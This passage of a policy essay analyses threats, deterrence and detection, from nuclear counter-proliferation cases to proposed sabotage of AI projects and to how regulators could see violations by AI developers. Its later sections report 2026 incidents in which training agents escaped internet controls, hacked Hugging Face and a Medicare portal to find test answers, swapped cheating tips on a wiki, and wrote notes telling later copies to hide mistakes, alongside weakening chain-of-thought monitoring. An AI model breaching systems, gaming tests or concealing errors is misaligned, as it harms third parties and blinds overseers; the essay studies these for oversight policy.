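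A threat to attack a rival's unfinished project differs from preventive action as long as the rival can avoid the attack by stopping. This difference is hard to maintain in practice because the attacker may not know whether the rival has stopped.

### When a strike is worth its cost

A state may well want to carry out a threat to destroy a rival's unfinished project, because doing so prevents the damage, unlike a fine after an accident. It has to act before the rival finishes the project and can hit back. Its main difficulty is knowing whether the project exists.

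Suppose a strike would do the attacker 10 units of harm, through retaliation and lost friends, and the rival's success would do it 40. A strike that always works prevents 40 units of harm if the project exists and none if it doesn't, so striking is worthwhile if the attacker thinks the project is at least 25 per cent likely to exist. If the strike works only half the time, it prevents an average of 20 units when the project exists, so the attacker has to be at least 50 per cent sure. If the strike would only delay the project, and the delay would prevent less than 10 units of harm, striking is not worthwhile even when the project certainly exists.

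Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its opponents can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build a weapon secretly and reveal it when finished. The opponents know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

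To see how much the evidence matters, suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has a project. The attacker then looks for a warning sign, such as unusual purchases of equipment.

| | Good intelligence | Poor intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if there is a project | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the sign if there is none | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker's belief once it sees the sign | 69% | 27% |
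| Strike that always works | worth it | worth it |
| Strike that works half the time | worth it | not worth it |

Suppose an attacker's strikes always work. If its intelligence is good, starting a project raises the rival's risk of attack from 10 to 90 per cent, which is a strong reason not to start one. If its intelligence is poor, starting a project raises the risk only from 40 to 60 per cent. A rival that hides its project well therefore weakens the threat, and a state without a project faces four times the risk it would if the attacker had good intelligence.

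The table also shows why better weapons can make mistakes more common. An attacker whose strikes work half the time would ignore the poor intelligence. One whose strikes always work would act on it, and 73 per cent of its strikes would hit states that had no project. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to fall on states that are not arming. (The example keeps the initial 20 per cent fixed. In reality it would depend on the threat, since fewer states would start a project if they expected an attack.)

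### South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s the United States pressed two allies to give up suspected nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had started his in secret after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. American officials began to uncover the programme in late 1974, mainly because of South Korea's attempts to buy equipment abroad, including a French reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

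Buying the reprocessing plant broke no rule, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea ratified in April 1975, allows civilian reprocessing under international inspection. Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* that when the American ambassador asked South Korea to cancel the purchase that September, the acting foreign minister refused and said that Japan was doing the same thing. A month later South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. The deputy secretary of state replied that it could produce 20kg of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted that this was a "devastating" point.

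Officials in Washington chose a modest threat. In the *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, two White House aides proposed telling South Korea that the plant could jeopardise an American loan for its second US-built power reactor, and offering it a share in a future regional plant. After South Korea refused to cancel, State Department officials wanted to specify the sum at stake, $249m in reactor credits, according to a paper released by the National Security Archive. The United States would have lost very little by withholding the credits. Threatening to withdraw more troops would have been less believable, and would have confirmed the fear that made Park want a bomb.

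Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. American pressure was one of several reasons. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, wanted a veto over reprocessing the fuel, and a French official had said that France would not object to cancellation if its company recovered its costs. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* treats Canadian and French help as essential. South Korea also delayed its decision while it bargained over what it would get in return.

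Taiwan gave in more often but less completely. In 1973 a visiting American team warned that suspicious research would put nuclear cooperation at risk. In September 1976 the United States had firm evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology and demanded that it stop. Taiwan promised to do so, but within months its main nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch supplier (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). An international inspector then found an opening in the research reactor's fuel pond through which Taiwan could have removed fuel unobserved.

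The next American demand, in March 1977, was much broader. It required Taiwan to suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and stay out of uranium enrichment. Taiwan agreed, but in 1978 American inspectors began to suspect a secret enrichment programme at a military institute, and the United States protested a third time. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2007) calls even these high-level approaches an "incomplete success".

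In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute disappeared. The CIA had recruited agents inside the institute, and soon after the disappearance American officials found a laboratory there that broke the earlier agreements. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but the United States made it dismantle the laboratory and shut down the reactor.

Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, so it could hardly doubt that defiance would have serious consequences. It seems to have doubted that the Americans would notice. The United States kept the probability of detection high through repeated visits and a source inside the project, but an enemy would not have allowed the visits.

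### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

South Korea and Taiwan had already begun nuclear weapons programmes by the time the United States confronted them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that threats of sanctions are most effective before a state starts such a programme. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions more likely, including one in 1978 that let the president suspend nuclear exports to a government that had violated its safeguards. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

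Miller's explanation is again the selection problem. A state that relies on American trade and protection has a lot to lose, so it gives up on nuclear weapons before it is sanctioned. The states that go ahead are isolated and can bear the punishment, so the sanctions that the United States does impose rarely work. In Miller's data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy changed. Many of those states also had American military protection and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the threat of sanctions.

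The laws only loosely constrained the United States. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Pakistan became a valuable partner, and in 1981 Congress allowed the aid to resume. The United States stopped it again in 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left and Pakistan was able to build a bomb. A government estimating q in the 1980s would have had to consider its own usefulness to Washington.

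Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, accepts that a credible threat can stop a nuclear programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. This follows from the logic of deterrence, because a state that expected sanctions when it began learns nothing new when they are imposed. Taiwan, for example, had apparently expected to avoid sanctions.

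North Korea did not depend on the United States and was hard to attack. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and a war might have killed an enormous number of people. The United States negotiated a freeze with North Korea instead. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

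On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was open to international inspection. Israel's government said it would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. This was a standing threat to other states as well as Iraq, and Israel acted on it in 2007 when it bombed a suspected reactor in Syria.

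In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reassess the raid. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no organised programme before 1981. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower, and it wasted much effort. Even so, it was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme ten years later.

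The raid thus replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a set of sites they did not know about, a move from the first column of the table towards the second. It clearly did not deter Saddam, perhaps because he learned from it that he could expect to be bombed even for a civilian reactor. A defender of the raid could argue that he would have sought a bomb sooner or later and that Israel gained time, but nobody can test this.

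After the Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and prove that it had done so. Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991, without keeping records that could have convinced anyone, and then obstructed inspectors for years. By 2002 the American and British governments did not believe that it had complied. Inspectors returned that November and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003, when the United States led an invasion. American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no stockpiles of the other weapons.

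Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory that an attacker expecting an easy victory does not need to be very sure its rival is pursuing weapons. Saddam also had a reason to look guilty. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. Removing him had been official American policy since 1998, so even perfect records of Iraq's weapons probably would not have saved him.

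### Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement contained an unusual commitment device. If one of the parties complained to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain could restore the sanctions alone, even if Russia and China objected.

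Iran had no comparable protection if it complied. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. By June 2025 it had more than 400kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

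In March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear bomb. On 13 June, two days before the next round of talks between Iran and the United States, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, commanders and scientists. American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, including an enrichment plant buried inside a mountain. Israel and the United States were acting against what Iran could soon do, whether or not it had decided to build a bomb.

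The bombing did great damage but made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process on 28 August. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, explained where the uranium was and resumed talks with the United States. Iran's response did not satisfy them. Russia and China proposed a delay, but the Council voted it down, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

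The mechanism worked as a commitment device. It was due to expire in October, so the Europeans had to use it before then or lose it, which probably made their threat more believable. But Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which weakened the penalty, and the sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

On 28 February 2026, during another period of negotiation, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. After two campaigns in nine months, Iran's leaders can hardly doubt that these governments carry out their threats. They have much less reason to think concessions would protect them, since both attacks came between rounds of talks. It is too soon to tell whether Iran will react as Iraq did after Osirak, because Iraq's secret programme took most of a decade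 to become dangerous.

Miller (2019) recommended that governments using sanctions against a nuclear programme make such bargains more attractive by delivering relief promptly after a deal, perhaps with export credits to encourage trade. Miller also recommended that they be prepared to lift sanctions in return for nuclear concessions alone, without requiring better behaviour on other issues.

### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

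*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the idea of preventive threats to AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect that a state with vastly better AI than its rivals could dominate them, or could lose control of the technology and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage the project before either can happen, and they think the prospect of sabotage would deter states from attempting it.

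Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in a position they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A worried state could start by spying on a project, then have insiders quietly spoil a training run, then attack data centres or their power supply with malicious software, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection.

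Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens a state that is still developing an AI system and may have broken no law or agreement. Despite its name, it is closer to Israel's threat, after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, to stop other enemies from building nuclear weapons than to mutual assured destruction, which threatens a state that uses them.

Critics question what would trigger the sabotage. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. Because models improve gradually, a state could always wait another month before attacking, and a developer could always tell itself that the next training run was not yet a bid for dominance. If the state set the threshold early enough to be safe, it would be threatening ordinary commercial research.

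*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out one development, AI systems that conduct AI research with almost no human involvement, because their progress might accelerate too quickly for anyone to respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence has often worked without precise lines and that states can clarify their lines over time. A vague line may restrain a cautious government, but like a vague regulation, it also makes lawful work look risky.

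The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a second problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Rivals can see large data centres, but satellites can't photograph a better algorithm, and a project could leap ahead between observations. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that AI companies employ thousands of people and are easy to spy on, and that rivals don't need to see everything. That may be true of poorly protected companies. But a company that improves its security to stop criminals from stealing its models would also shut out foreign spies, leaving rival governments to act on worse information.

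The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. If sabotage delayed a training run by only a few months, the saboteur would have to keep repeating it or escalate. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three researchers at the policy institute RAND, warned that such a policy could itself lead to conflict.

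The commitment problem returns at the top of the ladder. A state might accept second place rather than bomb a data centre in the United States or China, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power. Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* was that a state can threaten an action that only raises the risk of a war it would never start on purpose. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely on a ladder of small steps for a similar reason.

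How well this works depends on how bad the rival's success would be. Suppose sabotage always succeeds and does the saboteur 10 units of harm, with a 1 per cent chance of a war that would do another 5,000. The expected harm is then 60. If the rival's success would do 40 units of harm, as before, the threat is not credible even when the saboteur is certain that the project exists. If the rival's success would be as bad as the war, sabotage is worthwhile once the saboteur thinks that success has a 1.2 per cent chance of happening. The threat is then easy to believe, but nearly any large AI project could trigger it.

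People who disagree about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) often disagree about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that estimates of this risk vary widely, with those of Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end. They regard a decisive advantage from AI as speculative, because the leading state would have to reduce the damage from its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. Governments might still act because they fear a rival will gain such an advantage.

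### How the leading state could reassure the others

The state with the best AI could try to make its own success less frightening, instead of making sabotage more frightening. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They call this restraint. It is meant to benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

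The United States would not have to convince a rival completely of its restraint. Suppose the rival would strike if it thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that the United States would use AI to crush it. It sees an 80 per cent chance that AI could provide the power to do this, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get that power, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The product is 28 per cent, so the rival strikes. If a gesture of restraint lowered the last figure to 60 per cent, the product would fall to 24 per cent and the rival would hold off. The gesture might not have to work for ever, because the rival might expect to catch up.

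The simplest gesture a country can make is a public promise not to dominate others, which would damage its reputation if broken. But the gains from domination could far outweigh that damage, so an aggressive government would gladly make the promise and break it once it was strong enough. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to retaliate. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

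A sincere promise has a different weakness, which is that the government's aims may later change (the "type shift problem"). A rival might believe that today's president has no wish to dominate anyone and still fear a later president, or fear what the same president would want once domination became easy.

Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would change what a future government could do. Some of these would not require a technical breakthrough, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, or changing who in the government may use the most powerful systems and how. The strongest measures would make domination difficult or impossible, but many depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States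 was about to gain such an advantage and wanted to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and say states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

A private company cannot avoid such threats by keeping its distance from the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. A developer could obey every law in its own country and still become a target because of what a foreign government thought the developer's government might do with the results.

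## Which violations by AI developers can an authority see?

A government has better access to developers on its own territory than a foreign spy does, but it still sees some violations far more easily than others. How easily it can see a violation depends largely on what evidence the violation leaves and who holds that evidence.

| Violation | Trace | Who can see it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
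| Releasing a model before the law allows it | The product itself | Anyone | Hours |
| Not publishing a required document | A gap on the company's website | Anyone who checks | Days after the deadline |
| Not declaring a very large training run | Chips, electricity use, computing records | Staff and cloud providers; outsiders see only the data centre | Months, often until release |
| Skipping a safety test | Missing test records | Staff, and inspectors with access | Months, or until someone inspects |
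| Using an unsafe model inside the company | Company logs, sometimes damage elsewhere | Staff, and any victim | Days if a victim is alert, otherwise months |
| Making a false safety claim | A mismatch with the company's records or the model's behaviour | Staff, and outside testers after release | Weeks to years |
| Not reporting an incident | Company logs, traces on other people's computers | Staff, victims, outside researchers | Weeks to months, perhaps for ever |

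The delays are rough estimates, based partly on incidents in 2026.

Anyone can notice a missing document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company manages the risks of its most advanced models. Journalists would soon notice if it disappeared from the company's website, but they could not tell from reading it whether the staff follow it.

Lawmakers can exploit this difference. If developers must file a report on every required test, a developer that skips a test must either file nothing, which the regulator will notice, or invent the results. Inventing them is riskier than quietly skipping the test, because it usually takes several people and carries a heavier penalty. But a forged report is hard for an outsider to recognise. The 90 per cent chance of detection assumed earlier for a missing test report therefore applies only to developers that would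 not forge one.

Very large training runs are harder to see than the buildings that house them. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about a month to do that many, and 100,000 would take three days. A satellite can photograph a data centre of either size, but the image cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

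### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps on its own. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers and posted on other people's websites without permission. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. The incidents did not necessarily break a rule, but they show how long it can take to notice conduct that a rule might forbid.

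| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active | 11–13 July | 18 June | Late May to July |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August | Weeks before September, according to unnamed employees |
| Affected party knew | By 16 July | 11 September, the day after OpenAI's email arrived | June, when moderators began deleting pages |
| Public knew of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September | 4 September |
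| Who uncovered it | The victim, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Outside researchers |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into the site to look for the answers. OpenAI had missed several warnings by then. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of some internal software. They took the software offline, then restarted the tests two days later.

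Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alarm led its staff to credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. That was nine days after the attack began and 55 days after the agents first got round the controls on internet access. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help.

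The Australian government had no such clue. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

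Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

Several news reports credit outside researchers with uncovering incidents that OpenAI had kept quiet. This is accurate for the German wiki, at least in that the public learned about it from outsiders. On 4 September, a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that agents had used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in their tests. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*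 (2026), and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

OpenAI had probably known about the agents' activity for some time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, recounts that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Regulators may also have known before the public. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only once journalists were asking about it.

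Other investigators then started looking. Within five days, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six groups had each found signs of the agents on more than ten other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher set up in 2008. The man who hosts the German wiki said OpenAI first contacted him a few hours after Reuters showed the company its findings.

But outsiders could not have found every breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review of past training and testing, which goes back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and, according to Information Age, costs more than $500,000 a day. By October OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

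### What this implies about p

An authority can learn of a hidden incident from outsiders or from the developer. Call the chance that outsiders notice it and trace it a, the chance that the developer finds it b, and the chance that the developer then reports it c. If outsiders and the developer search independently, the overall chance of detection is

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b·c).

If a is 10 per cent, b is 80 per cent and c is 90 per cent, p is about 75 per cent. But a developer deciding whether to conceal an incident controls c, and if it sets c to zero, p falls to 10 per cent. With a $1bn penalty and a follow-through probability of 0.5, the expected penalty for concealment is then $50m, half of what the developer in the earlier example would gain by skipping a test.

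The 2026 cases suggest that *a* varies widely. It was high for the attack on Hugging Face, which involved thousands of separate actions against a company with its own security staff. It was close to zero for a single quiet intrusion into an old government portal. The traces on the wiki were public, yet about three months passed before anyone outside worked out what the traces were, even though roughly half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A developer that wanted to hide a violation would be more careful, so *a* is probably lower for deliberate violations than for accidents like these.

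None of this gives a figure for p, because we know only about the incidents that someone found. The average delay among known cases is also too short, because a breach from June 2026 that takes two years to discover cannot be in the record yet. In September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour by its models, and cautioned that these examples did not measure how often it happens, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

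An authority could roughly estimate what it is missing by comparing independent searches, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. One researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used, and the Nightingale Collective counted 23. Nobody has published the overlap, but suppose it was 15. The second search would then have found 83 per cent of the first search's sites, which suggests that it found about 83 per cent of all the sites and that the total is about 28. If the overlap was only 6, the estimated total would be 69. Both estimates would probably be too low, because many of the investigators searched for the same strings of text and would have missed the same sites.

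### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A duty to report incidents is meant to raise c. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Nolan gives deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but Article 55 itself doesn't specify a number of days. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers a little assurance.

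Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered the wiki or Hugging Face incidents. OpenAI has set its own deadlines. It promises to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a closer look. Cases that involve third parties can take longer, though a government such as Australia's would most want to hear about those. Disclosure could be faster, since OpenAI had discovered some of its six September cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

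A developer can report only what it knows. A rule that punishes a developer only for unreported incidents it knew about also gives it a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI could have avoided considerable expense and embarrassment by not reviewing its old logs. A reporting duty would work better if developers also had to keep logs for a fixed period and search them.

Whistleblowers can expose an incident that managers have decided to hide. People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through the AI Office's online tool and answer follow-up questions there. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two other channels, neither anonymous. The first is a general complaints tool, which does not cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The second lets businesses that build products on someone else's model complain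 about breaches of those duties, but these businesses rarely know what happens inside the company that trained the model.

The chance that someone reports a violation rises with the number of people who know about it. If each insider has a 3 per cent chance of telling the authority, independently of the others, the authority has a 46 per cent chance of hearing about a violation known to 20 people and a 9 per cent chance of hearing about one known to three. Some OpenAI employees talked about the wiki to Reuters rather than to an authority. They said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation since August 2026, though this may do little for an engineer in San Francisco. No whistleblower could have reported the Medicare breach in July, because apparently nobody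 at OpenAI had noticed it.

### Questions, tests and visiting evaluators

An authority can also question developers directly. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A question backed by law is harder to ignore than a politician's letter. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

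An authority's questions work best when it already knows roughly what to ask about. In August, fifteen American state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack and of any earlier intrusions. They based their account of events on "public reporting" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), having learned of the attack much as everyone else did. The demand to preserve records may be more useful than an immediate answer, because it makes destroying the evidence a separate and riskier offence.

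The Commission can also test a model itself, which would help it spot false safety claims. If a developer says that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the Commission measures 80 per cent, the Commission has reason to question the claim. But a test only shows how one version of a model behaves under test conditions. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agents were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The Commission would have learned little about them by testing the product on sale.

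Outside evaluators working at the company can see more if the company lets them choose where to look. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. They could study what the agents had done and thought, which no satellite or product test would reveal. But OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation were out of scope (METR 2026). Those limits excluded the first weeks of the wiki activity, which became public nine days after the August reports on the attack.

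METR took no payment for the work, but David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay in a company's good graces to keep their access. An evaluator that found a skipped test might hesitate to publicise it if the company could refuse to invite the evaluator back. A law could reduce this problem by letting the authority appoint the evaluators, guaranteeing them access for a fixed term and permitting them to report violations directly. The evaluators would still have to find the relevant records among billions of runs.

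### Checking computing use

In a November 2026 open letter, several policy groups urged EU leaders to develop ways to verify what developers say about their computing use and test results. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations.

A developer would have to account for all the chip-hours its data centre supplies, which for 100,000 chips is 876 million a year. At the speed assumed above, an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the total. An inspector who examined 300 chip-hours chosen at random would have a 91 per cent chance of selecting at least one from the hidden run. The inspector therefore does not need to check everything, provided the developer has no secret chips and the inspector can distinguish training from other work.

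In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI development without exposing companies' secrets. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

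Compute checks would also reveal some violations much better than others. OpenAI describes the research model behind the Hugging Face attack as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main commercial models at the time. An authority that monitored computing use could have known that such a model existed, even though OpenAI did not plan to sell it. But the number of calculations would not have shown the authority that the model's agents were leaving one another messages, or whether anyone had tested the model properly.

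### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers themselves rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language as it works. OpenAI's plan for preventing another attack includes more of this monitoring. Yet Nolan reports that, according to OpenAI, the chain of thought of its newest model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

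Models can also leave misleading records. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI found that about 2 per cent of the internal summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training contained instructions for later copies of the model to hide mistakes or invent missing data. The share was much smaller for Astra. An inspector using such summaries would need to check them against the raw logs.

In the formula for p, weaker monitoring lowers b, the chance that the developer finds an incident. If b fell from 80 to 40 per cent in the earlier example, p would fall from about 75 to 42 per cent, even if the developer remained as willing to report what it found. A heavier penalty for failing to report would not help with the additional missed incidents, because the developer would not know about them. A precursor rule could address them more directly by forbidding developers to run powerful agents that they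 cannot adequately monitor, but an inspector would then have to judge what counts as adequate.

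## How credible are the present threats against AI developers?

Once officials learn of a violation, the threat to a developer depends on how large a penalty the law allows and whether officials will impose it. The maximum penalties vary enormously. The table shows how long a developer with annual revenue of $40bn would take to bring in enough revenue to cover each one.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
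|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is higher | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | 13 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |

The maximum European fine for this developer is $1.2bn. If skipping a test would gain it $100m and the authority never punishes anyone by mistake, the maximum fine deters it if p × q, the overall chance of punishment, is above about 8 per cent. A $1m fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. Under either American safety law, a court would have to find about a hundred separate violations, or dozens at New York's higher rate, before the total fine affected the developer's decision.

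A developer may also want to avoid losing such a case because a judgment that it broke a safety law could frighten investors and help the next person who sues. Officials impose small fines more readily than large ones, as the FAA did with Boeing, but a fine must still cost the company something to deter it, even if officials impose it every time.

### The European Union's first requests

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct failures and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In serious cases, it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

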